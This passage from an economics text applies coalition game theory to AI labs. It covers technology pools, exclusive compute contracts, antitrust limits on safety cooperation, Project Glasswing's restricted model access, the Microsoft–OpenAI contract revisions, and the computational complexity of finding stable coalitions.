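The difference matters when a pool gives its members an advantage over competitors. Suppose four labs, with the same costs and customers as in the earlier Cournot example, can share technology but sell separately. Each member's serving cost falls by $1 per million tokens for every partner. Profits are in billions of dollars a year.

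| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | All four earn | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.76 | 23.04 | $10.40 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 26 | $10.00 |
| 3 | 10.24 | 1.44 | 32.16 | $9.20 |
| 4 | 9 | – | 36 | $8.00 |

All four labs join under open membership, since an outsider always gains by entering. Under exclusive membership, the pool stops at three. Adding the fourth lab would maximize the labs' joint earnings and give customers the lowest price, but each existing member would lose 1.24 because the new member would become a stronger competitor.

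Francis Bloch's *Endogenous Structures of Associations in Oligopolies* (1995) studies pools of this kind and finds that about three quarters of the firms form one large association and leave the rest to form another. Sang-Seung Yi's *Stable Coalition Structures with Externalities* (1997) compares membership rules more generally. When pools harm outsiders, open membership tends to bring everyone in, while letting members refuse entry often keeps the pool smaller.

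An entry fee could get the outsider into the pool in the four-lab example. The outsider would gain 7.56 by joining, so it could pay the three members the 3.72 they would lose in total. The pool therefore stays closed only if something prevents the payment, for instance if the labs disagree about what the technology is worth or do not trust the newcomer to protect it. Bloch and Yi leave out such payments.

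### Contracts that deter entry

A company can also keep rivals out through contracts with its customers. Writers of the Chicago school of antitrust, such as Robert Bork in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), doubted that this would often be profitable. Suppose a cloud provider would earn an extra 8 from a lab if it faced no competition. The lab would lose 12, because it would pay more for compute and buy less of it. The lab would therefore demand at least 12 to sign an exclusive contract, which is more than the provider would gain. They argued that if companies sign such contracts anyway, the contracts must have some other benefit, such as making a data centre a safe investment.

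Economists have since found two ways around this objection. In *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton show that the money can come from the rival. Suppose a lab values a year's use of a cluster at 100, and the existing provider can supply it for 50. A newcomer may arrive later, and its cost is equally likely to be 20, 40 or too high to compete. Without a contract, a newcomer with a cost of 20 or 40 would win the lab's business at just under 50. Otherwise, the provider would charge 100. On average, the lab would gain 33.3 and the provider 16.7.

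Now the provider offers a price of 65, with a penalty of 40 if the lab switches. A newcomer must charge less than 25 to attract the lab, so one with a cost of 40 stays out even though its cost is lower than the provider's. The lab gains at least 35. The provider earns 15 if the lab stays and 40 if it leaves, or 23.3 on average. Both have reason to sign, at the newcomers' expense. A penalty of 15, the profit the provider would lose on the sale, would still let any newcomer with a cost below 50 compete.

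Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley gave a different answer in *Naked Exclusion* (1991). Suppose there are four labs like the one in the Chicago example, and a new provider can cover its fixed costs only if at least three of them are free to buy from it. A lab that expects the others to sign exclusive contracts loses nothing by signing too, since its refusal would not bring in the new provider. All four may sign for almost no payment, although together they lose 48 and the existing provider gains only 32. But if each lab expects the others to refuse, it will refuse too.

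Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000), in their comment on that paper, show that the incumbent does not need such pessimism. It can pay two labs 12 each and make the other two no offer. The new provider then stays out, and the incumbent keeps 32 − 24 = 8. Approaching the labs one after another is even cheaper. The first lab knows that if it refuses, the incumbent can still afford to sign two of the others, so it may as well accept a token payment. The second lab is in the same position. The four labs could prevent this by making a binding agreement not to sign with the incumbent, so a pool of buyers can keep a market open.

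### Data centres and long contracts

The assumption about scale is plausible because AI infrastructure is expensive. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. A new provider of large training clusters needs several big customers to cover its costs, and few exist.

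Long contracts may reserve customers for existing providers. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy 38 billion dollars of computing from Amazon Web Services over seven years. But Amazon also supplies Anthropic, and OpenAI buys from several other providers, so the deal is not exclusive on either side. Long contracts can also help newcomers. CoreWeave, a younger cloud company, used its customers' long commitments to borrow money for building data centres.

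A contract's length is weak evidence that it excludes rivals. It is more useful to know whether the lab may buy elsewhere, whether the provider may sell to the lab's competitors, and whether the charge for leaving exceeds what the provider would lose. These terms are usually secret. During a chip shortage, a long contract can exclude rivals even without such terms, because the reserved capacity is no longer for sale.

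### Project Glasswing

The clearest recent case of restricted access is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release generally because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic instead gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

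Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to share information with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days.

Anthropic is a veto player in this pool because nobody can use the model without its permission. Yet it gave away a large amount of usage at the start, which does not fit the prediction that a veto player takes everything. The partners could offer access to their own code and the ability to repair it, which Anthropic could not easily replace. Anthropic may also have gained future customers and influence over security standards.

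The security case for such a pool is that an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, so giving defenders the model first can prevent harm even if attackers obtain something similar later. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by July. But finding flaws is easier than fixing them, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the effort had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

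Outsiders benefit when members repair software that everyone uses, but they benefit less if the members keep what they learn private. The original agreements contained confidentiality terms, which Anthropic said the partners had requested. *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, asked the company to reconsider them. CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* reports that in May Anthropic told partners they could share findings, tools and code with outsiders, including other companies, regulators and the public, subject to the usual rules on responsible disclosure.

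Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the project could break American antitrust law. Google could secure its products while smaller competitors waited, and CrowdStrike had a tool that smaller security firms lacked. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also absent, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had chosen the members. She sees two legal risks: that competitors would use the technical information they exchanged to align their behaviour, and that they would be jointly refusing to deal with outsiders.

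The harm to competitors probably varies. Many smaller browsers use Google's open-source Chromium code, so they receive many of the same repairs. A small security firm gets no such benefit when a larger rival can test clients' systems with a better model. The charge of a joint refusal also depends on who chose the participants. Anthropic says it did, and a company that decides alone whom to supply is in a different position from competitors that agree to shut somebody out. Singh's argument would be much stronger if partners had influenced the choice.

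### From invitation to application

Access has widened since April. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join, in fields such as power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* puts the new total at about 200 and quotes a security researcher who complained that everyone else was "still outside the club". In October, Anthropic merged the project with an existing scheme for security professionals and opened it to applications (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

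The scheme has three tiers, whose terms appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main use | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks and checking for flaws | None by default |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | 75 |
| Specialized | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Testing critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

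Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 involving 50 attempts at simulated, multistage cyber operations. For users outside the scheme, Anthropic's safeguards blocked every attempt. With Defense access, 4 attempts succeeded, compared with 34 with Red Team access. The test measures offensive work, which the lowest tier does not permit, so it overstates the disadvantage of an ordinary security team. But the difference between the tiers could decide whether a firm that tests clients' defences can compete.

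This is closer to open membership, because the conditions for applicants are now published. Original Glasswing members still have an advantage because they enter the highest tier without a new review for the models they already use. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Firms that want to serve customers need separate approval. As of December 2026, Anthropic accepted applications for services in which a firm's own staff use Claude and for some defensive products, but not for products whose customers can prompt the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its own security product, Claude Security, runs on its newest restricted model. The limits on other firms' products have a security purpose, since a customer who can prompt the model could misuse it, but they also let a supplier decide what its competitors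 may sell. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might take over this kind of work in the medium term, which would reduce this conflict of interest if that body also controlled admission.

### Antitrust and safety cooperation

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as price fixing, without examining their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

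An agreement to pause AI development could fall into the more dangerous category because it limits what competitors produce. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four versions of Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal that labs pause after a model shows dangerous capabilities.

| Version | Who decides on the pause | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
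|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab alone | Little |
| Pausing agreement | Labs commit to one another by contract | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each lab promises an auditor to pause if any lab's model fails | Some, though objective tests would help the defence |
| Legal requirement | The government | None |

Until the government orders a pause, each step that makes a voluntary one more credible to rivals also makes it look more like an unlawful agreement.

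Joint testing and incident reporting would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but legal uncertainty may still deter companies. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in a joint exercise in 2025.

Felstead proposes safe harbours, rules that protect specified kinds of cooperation. Under an existing law on joint research, courts must apply the rule of reason, and participants can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review. He also favours an exemption for sharing information about risks, modelled on one that Congress created for cybersecurity in 2015.

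Singh is more suspicious of companies that cite danger as a reason to cooperate. She recalls that OpenAI first withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm the company feared did not follow the model's release. She also warns that a group's best practices can become industry standards that newcomers struggle to meet. A safe harbour could then protect the established labs from competition as well as lawsuits.

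Membership rules can help tell the two apart. In the earlier safety pacts, each additional lab that held back made the existing members better off, so they had no reason to refuse one. In the four-lab technology pool, a newcomer left each member 1.24 worse off. A safety group that turns away a lab willing to accept its obligations therefore deserves scrutiny, unless joining would give that lab something dangerous. Glasswing falls under this exception, so its security claims need a separate check, such as whether members still have exclusive access after they have repaired the flaws.

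There has been little official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Those guidelines would have helped frontier labs little anyway, because their safety zones covered only groups with at most 20 per cent of a market, or joint research that faced at least three independent rivals. In February 2026, the two agencies began a public inquiry into new guidance. Neither Felstead nor Singh reports an enforcement action against an AI safety collaboration.

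Both point to an existing procedure that lets companies describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask in advance whether it would object. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department used a faster version for companies that worked together to supply protective equipment. According to Singh, such a review of Glasswing could limit how long access stays exclusive and what members may exchange. A favourable answer would not bind private plaintiffs, who bring most American antitrust cases.

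### What weakens exclusion

Rival developers limit how long a restricted model remains exceptional. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. By November, it listed a score of 61 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber in a test of cyber operations, next to 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The two companies used different tasks, so the scores do not establish that the models are equally capable. Mythos 5.2 also costs about a third as much per token as participants were due to pay for Mythos Preview, which is another sign that exclusion is weakening. Open-weight models weaken it further, because their developers cannot choose who uses them once they are public.

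Suppliers often have reason to keep several buyers in the market. Suppose a chip maker has one batch to sell, worth 10 to lab 1 and 9 to lab 2. While both labs can bid, the maker gets at least 9 in every core division. If lab 2 disappears, that minimum falls to zero. A supplier that foresees this will demand a high price for exclusivity or help a second buyer survive. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude models to their cloud customers, although Google and Microsoft also promote their own models.

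Governments can remove a veto or gain one themselves. The US government reviews applicants for Anthropic's highest tier, and earlier in 2026 it used export controls to suspend access to Mythos 5. During the suspension, meeting Anthropic's terms for membership was not enough to get access. Anthropic later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

More competition can make a pool fairer, but it can also leave the pool with no stable division. In the example where lab 1 earns 10 with either partner and 12 with both, suppose that labs 2 and 3 can now earn r together by using an open-weight model and rented compute. Lab 1 no longer has a veto and can keep at most 12 − r. At r = 3, it gets between 8 and 9, and at r = 4, it gets exactly 8, with 2 for each partner. At r = 5, no division is stable, because the pool would have to be worth at least 12.5 to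 give every pair as much as it could earn on its own.

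## Bargains whose outside options keep shifting

In the last example, a pool had a stable division until two of its members became able to earn 5 without the third. Labs that sign a multi-year contract face this risk throughout, because their outside options (what each would get by leaving) change as they train new models and find new customers. A division that is in the core when they sign can be outside it a year later.

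### Stability at every date

Kranich, Perea and Peters (2005), in *Core concepts for Dynamic TU Games*, study players who face a known sequence of games, one in each period. As Lehrer and Scarsini (2012), in *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games*, explain, the simplest of their three definitions, the classical core, lets coalitions leave only at the start. The strong sequential core lets a coalition leave at any date, as long as it then stays out. If payoffs simply add up over time, a plan that runs to date T passes this stricter test when

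x(S) from date t to T ≥ v(S) from date t to T

for every coalition S and every date t. Past payments drop out of the comparison, since a lab keeps them whether it stays or leaves.

Suppose labs A and B consider a two-year pool, with all figures in billions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| B alone | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| A and B together | 20 | 30 | 50 |
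| Equal split: each lab | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Retimed payments: A | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Retimed payments: B | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The equal split gives each lab 25, which is more than it could earn alone over the two years, so both have reason to sign. But once year 2 begins, A can earn 20 alone and would get only 15 by staying in the pool, so it leaves. The retimed payments give the labs the same totals and remove A's reason to leave. B still gets 10 in year 2, twice what it could earn alone.

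Many other schedules work, but A must receive between 20 and 25 in year 2 and between 24 and 41 over both years. The classical core imposes only the second condition, so in this example the stricter test adds a limit on when the labs receive their money but not on how much each can get in total.

With three labs, retiming may not be enough. Suppose that in year 1 all three together earn 3, while smaller groups earn nothing. In year 2 they play the majority game, in which any two can take a prize of 1. An equal split of the total of 4 easily passes the classical test. Yet the majority game has an empty core, so in year 2 some pair could always gain by leaving. The pool can prevent this by holding back 0.5 from year 1 and paying it only to labs that stay. It then has 1.5 to distribute in year 2, enough to give each lab 0.5, so every pair gets the 1 it could take by leaving.

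Under the third definition, the weak sequential core, a departure counts only if the departing group would keep to its own plan. If A and B threatened to leave a larger pool and split their earnings equally each year, the other members could ignore them, because A would abandon B in year 2. The threat would count if A and B planned to use the retimed payments instead.

### When payments change the players

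Kranich and colleagues take the sequence of games as given. Lehrer and Scarsini let each period's game depend on what the players received in the period before, which better fits labs that reinvest their earnings. If B invests the extra 5 it gets in year 1 and can then earn 12 alone in year 2, it will refuse the 10 it was due. A and B would then together claim 32 from a pool worth 30. The payments meant to keep A in the pool would cause B to leave, unless B's investment also made the pool more valuable.

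A pool can also be more stable when future payoffs depend on past choices. In one of Lehrer and Scarsini's examples, any majority of an odd number of players can claim the whole prize, so every period's game has an empty core. The long-run plan is still stable because the prize available to a majority that leaves shrinks rapidly. Labs whose technology becomes outdated outside the pool are in a similar position. In the model, however, a group that leaves can never rejoin.

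### When nobody knows who will pull ahead

The retimed payments work because the labs know that A will become stronger. If A and B are equally likely to be the one worth 20, holding back A's money does not keep B in the pool when B becomes the stronger one.

The two labs can instead agree that each gets 10 in year 1, and that in year 2 the leader gets 20 and the other lab 10. Neither would then leave, and each expects 25 in total. Alternatively, they can split the year 2 total equally but have each lab deposit 5 in year 1, which it loses if it leaves. If the leader stays, it gets 15 plus its deposit of 5, which equals the 20 it would earn outside. Both labs end up with 25 whoever pulls ahead, so the deposits also insure them against falling behind. Under the first agreement, the leader ends up with 30 and the other lab with 20.

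Large jumps in capability require large deposits. If the leader could earn 27 alone and the pool could earn 34, an equal split would give the leader 17, which is 10 less than it would earn alone. The deposit would therefore have to be 10, which is everything each lab earned in year 1.

### Promises that the stronger lab cannot make

Knowing who will pull ahead can also prevent a pool from forming. Suppose the pool itself puts A ahead, perhaps because A learns more from B's data than B learns from A's. If they never pool, each earns 4 in year 1 and 12 in year 2, or 16 in total. If they do pool, they earn only 10 together in year 1. Year 2 is as before, with A worth 20 alone, B worth 5 alone, and both worth 30 together.

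Pooling would produce 40, compared with 32 if they stay apart. But in year 2, A will be able to demand up to 25, leaving B with 5. Even if A gives B all 10 from year 1, B can count on only 15, so it refuses to join. A promise to take no more than 20 in year 2 would solve the problem if A kept it, because B would then need only 6 from year 1 to join. Although A benefits from making this promise now, it will have an incentive to break it in year 2.

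James Fearon analysed this problem between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A declining state may fight now because its rising rival cannot commit to not exploiting its strength later. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause several such bargaining failures, because the rising side cannot give up enough today to offset what it will take later. For the labs, the bargain depends on how much A can give B at the start. If the pool earned 20 in year 1, A could pay B 12 and both would gain. A could also borrow against its future earnings or give B shares in its business.

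Investments made specifically for a partnership create a related problem, which economists call hold-up. Suppose B could spend 6 on a data centre designed around A's training methods. It would add 10 to the pool's earnings and be worth nothing elsewhere. Once B has built it, A can reopen negotiations and insist on half of the added earnings. B would get back only 5 after spending 6, so it does not build, and the labs miss a net gain of 4. If A pays 2 of the cost in advance, B gains 1 and A gains 3. B would also be less exposed to hold-up if it could rent the data centre to other customers.

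### Contracts that depend on capability

A contract that pays the leader more needs a way to identify the leader. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, is an obvious candidate. In data through June 2026, Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.00, with uncertainty ranges of about 158 to 170 and 158 to 169. Under the agreement that gives the leader 20 billion dollars and the other lab 10 billion, a lead of 0.29 points would be worth 10 billion dollars. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks, so the lab that leads on the payment date might not still lead a few months later.

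A sliding scale makes small errors less expensive. If each lab gets $15 billion, plus or minus $1 billion for every point it leads or trails by, up to $5 billion, a lead of 0.29 points moves only $0.29 billion. But the labs can still influence the measurement by training for the benchmarks, timing a release or keeping their best model private. A lab's score may also be a poor measure of its outside option, which depends on its customers, chips and money too. A lab that is 2 points behind but has spare data centres may find it easier to leave than the leader would.

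### How quickly the lead changes

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days from March 2023. After that, 17 models led it through June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* concludes that competition has become much fiercer.

Counting changes in the leading model overstates how often one lab displaces another, because a developer's new model can replace its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and OpenAI stayed ahead for more than six months in a row. Epoch's scores also put OpenAI first from April 2025 through June 2026, except for about three weeks in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. At least eight models led during that period, but the leading lab changed only twice.

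The changes are also small. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or just under 2 points every seven weeks. Epoch cautions that some leads ended when another model scored higher by an amount within the margin of error, and that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several leads. The index is therefore good evidence that no single model stays ahead for long, but much weaker evidence that the labs' bargaining positions change every seven weeks.

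### Insurance against falling behind

Frequent changes of leader could break up a pool, because each new leader has a reason to leave. But they could also hold it together, because the current leader may need the pool later.

Suppose that every year one lab could earn 20 alone and the other 5, while together they earn 30 and split it equally. The leader stays ahead the following year with probability q, and each lab values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's. If a departure ends the pool for good, a leader that leaves gains 5 immediately. In the long run, however, it averages only 12.5 a year alone, compared with 15 in the pool. Adding up both streams of income shows that the leader stays when

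δ(2 − q) ≥ 1.

| Chance that the leader is still ahead next year | Lowest δ at which it stays |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.91 |
| 100% | It always leaves |

Turnover thus favours the pool in this model. OpenAI's long run at the top of Epoch's index suggests a high q, at least by that measure, which would give the leader less reason to share. A lab would also have less reason to share if it believed its current lead would become permanent, for instance because its models had begun to speed up its own research, and it would leave the pool when the others most needed insurance.

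The threat to end the pool for good is also doubtful. Once the leader has left, both labs would gain by forming a new pool that gave the leader at least 20 and the laggard between 5 and 10. If they expect this, the leader can demand 20 every year without leaving. The pool survives, but it no longer fully insures the laggard. Deposits would restore the insurance if the labs made them before either knew which would be ahead.

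### Microsoft and OpenAI

The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI has lasted since 2019 even though both companies have gained alternatives. Microsoft first invested $1 billion, and its total investment later passed $13 billion. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that, in return, Microsoft became the exclusive provider of OpenAI's technology to businesses and that OpenAI could run only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

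Payments between Microsoft and OpenAI ran in the reverse order of those that held the two-lab pool together. OpenAI, whose outside option was likely to grow, needed money early to buy compute and would repay Microsoft later out of revenue. By then it would have spent the investment and would have other partners to choose from. Microsoft protected itself with exclusive rights, a share of revenue and part ownership.

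The contract also included what became known as the AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Much of that definition is open to dispute, including which work counts and what it means to outperform people at it. OpenAI could itself declare that it had created AGI, and it stood to gain by doing so.

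OpenAI came to need more compute than Microsoft could supply, so in January 2025, when OpenAI announced the Stargate data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new computing capacity in place of exclusivity. The two companies agreed to a much broader revision in October, after nearly a year of difficult talks.

Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

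Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which gave it a better outside option. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would have to stay within compute limits. Compute is easier to measure than AGI, but it is an imperfect substitute. Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matched GPT-5 with far less compute.

The companies revised the deal again six months later. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider. According to The Irish Times, this was likely to clear the way for a 50 billion dollar arrangement with Amazon, over which Microsoft had reportedly considered legal action. OpenAI (2026) said its revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

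| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | Azure, with few exceptions | Main developer services only on Azure; some other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but products normally reach Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, until AGI | Exclusive until AGI; access to models through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | The payments and licence no longer depend on it |
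| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue, reportedly 20 per cent | The same, until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a cap |

A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The trade can benefit both sides. Suppose the licence is worth 10 a year to Microsoft for six years, but each year, including the first, there is a 15 per cent chance that AGI ends it. Its expected value is then about 35 instead of 60, so removing the AGI clause gives Microsoft almost 25. If removing the clause costs OpenAI the same amount, but ending exclusivity brings OpenAI 35 in sales and costs Microsoft only 15, each company gains about 10 from the trade.

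The companies first tried to improve the measurement of AGI by appointing a panel, and then stopped relying on it. Fixed dates are much easier for a court to enforce, but they do not adjust if OpenAI's technology improves far more than either side expects. A large enough jump could make the payments a reason to renegotiate again, though the cap limits that danger.

Shifting outside options are only part of the explanation. In 2025, OpenAI also needed Microsoft's support to restructure its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation. This gave Microsoft something close to a veto, so it could ask for better terms even where OpenAI had other suppliers.

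Owning part of OpenAI has helped Microsoft keep up with its partner's growth. In October 2025, its stake of about 27 per cent was worth roughly 135 billion dollars. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that the stake had fallen to 24 per cent by September 2026. At the 852 billion dollar valuation reported in April, the smaller stake would still be worth about 204 billion. The shares do not stop OpenAI from taking its business elsewhere, but they give Microsoft part of what OpenAI earns there.

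The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI has loosened without shrinking. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft received 10 billion dollars from OpenAI between July and September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. The average in the previous financial year was about 6 billion a quarter. Microsoft does not disclose how this money divides between the revenue share and cloud services, so the increase may mostly reflect OpenAI's demand for compute.

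Microsoft is also preparing to depend less on OpenAI. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, reported in June that the company was developing its own frontier models. OpenAI told The Irish Times that it was winding down transfers of frontier research beyond what Microsoft needs to sell its products. The terms of any renewal when the licence expires after 2032 will depend heavily on whether Microsoft's models can replace OpenAI's by then.

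## How hard it is to find or check a stable coalition

Whenever outside options change, the members of a pool have to recheck whether their division is stable. They may want to test whether a given division is in the core, test whether the core is empty, find a division in the core, or find the partition with the greatest total worth. Computer scientists call the last task coalition structure generation. It can have a solution even when the core is empty, as in the three-lab pool worth 12.

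Five labs can form 31 different coalitions and can be partitioned in 52 ways. Anyone who knew the worth of each coalition could check a proposed division in a spreadsheet, and a small linear program would find a division in the core or show that none exists. Even with externalities, the table of worths for five labs has only 151 entries. These numbers grow quickly as players are added.

| Players | Coalitions | Partitions |
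|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 52 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 5 × 10¹³ |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | About 8 × 10²³ |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | About 5 × 10¹¹⁵ |

Computation is therefore an obstacle for large populations of agents but not for a handful of developers. Developers are more likely to be held back by not knowing what each coalition is worth, since nobody has observed what, say, Google and Anthropic would earn in a pool without OpenAI. Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, consider missing information a much bigger obstacle than computation to using the core in practice.

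### Teams with helpful and harmful links

Some games can be described with far fewer numbers because a simple rule determines every coalition's worth. In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) study games on a network in which each link between two players has a weight, and a coalition's worth is the sum of the weights of the links among its members.

Suppose a planning agent and a coding agent add 5 by working together, so the link between them has a weight of 5. The link between the planner and a testing agent has a weight of 3. The coder and the tester compete for the same computing budget, so their link has a weight of −2. All three together are worth the sum of these weights, 6. Splitting each link's weight equally between its two agents gives the planner 4, the coder 1.5 and the tester 0.5. Under this split, which is also the Shapley value,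 no pair can do better by leaving.

Under this division, a coalition receives the full weight of its internal links plus half the weight of its links to outsiders. It receives less than its worth only if its links to outsiders add up to less than zero, which Deng and Papadimitriou call a negative cut. The coalition and the outsiders are then worth more apart than together, so no division can give both groups at least what they are worth alone. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when the network has no negative cut. For example, if the link between the coder and the tester falls to −4, the tester's links add up to −1. The three agents are then worth 4 together, but the planner and the coder are worth 5 without the tester, so the core is empty.

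If no link has a negative weight, there can be no negative cut, and the equal split of every link is always in the core. Any other division is in the core exactly when it comes from dividing each link's weight, in any proportions, between the two players it connects. A standard network-flow algorithm can check this quickly.

Once some links are negative, it is necessary to search for a negative cut, and there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to split 100 agents into two sides. Deng and Papadimitriou prove that this search is NP-complete. A correct answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but every known method that always finds one can take time that grows explosively with the size of the problem. A fast method for any NP-complete problem could be used to solve all of them quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

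The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a network can be split into two sides so that the total weight of the links between them exceeds a target. Deng and Papadimitriou reverse the sign of every link and add two players. They set the new players' links so that a negative cut exists exactly when the original network has a split above the target. A fast test for negative cuts would therefore also solve the original problem quickly. Testing a given division and calculating the smallest exit charge that would hold the players together are hard in the same way.

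### Short descriptions of large games

Network games cannot represent some situations, such as the majority game. But listing the worth of every coalition in a game with 50 agents would take about 10¹⁵ entries, so researchers look for shorter descriptions that can still represent any game.

In *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, Conitzer and Sandholm assume superadditivity and list only the coalitions that create new value by forming. Any other coalition is worth the most its members could produce by splitting into listed coalitions. This makes it easy to test whether a way of sharing the total value is stable, because if an unlisted coalition could gain by leaving, so could at least one of the listed coalitions inside it.

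Testing whether the core is empty remains NP-complete. Suppose there are 32 agents, and certain trios among the first 30 earn 3 each. The first 30 agents earn 60 if either of the last two joins them, and the last two also earn 60 as a pair. Each agent belongs to two of these three coalitions, so the full pool must earn 90 to give each coalition at least 60. It can earn that much only if the first 30 agents split into ten separate trios that each earn 3, adding 30 to the pair's 60. When many of the possible trios overlap, it is hard to decide whether such a split exists.

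In this description, the only hard step is computing what the full pool could earn. Given that number, a linear program can quickly determine whether the core is empty. The members of a pool that already operates may know its earnings, so this kind of hardness won't reliably conceal its instability.

*On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2008) studies games described by rules such as "add 5 to any team that has the coder but not the tester". Such rules can represent any game. Testing whether a division is stable and testing whether the core is empty are both intractable in general, but an empty core always has a short proof. In a game with n players, at most n coalitions are needed to show that the full pool cannot satisfy everyone, just as the three pairs did for the pool worth 12. With 50 agents, the proof needs at most 50 coalitions, but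 somebody has to find them among about 10¹⁵ possible coalitions.

Samuel Ieong and Yoav Shoham had shown earlier that both tests become fast when the network of interactions is close to a tree. So even a large team may be easy to analyse if its members deal mainly with one coordinator.

### Searching for the best partition

In a superadditive game, the full pool is always a best partition, so nobody needs to search for one. The search matters when large teams are too hard to coordinate. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* suggests that it also matters when large teams risk antitrust penalties.

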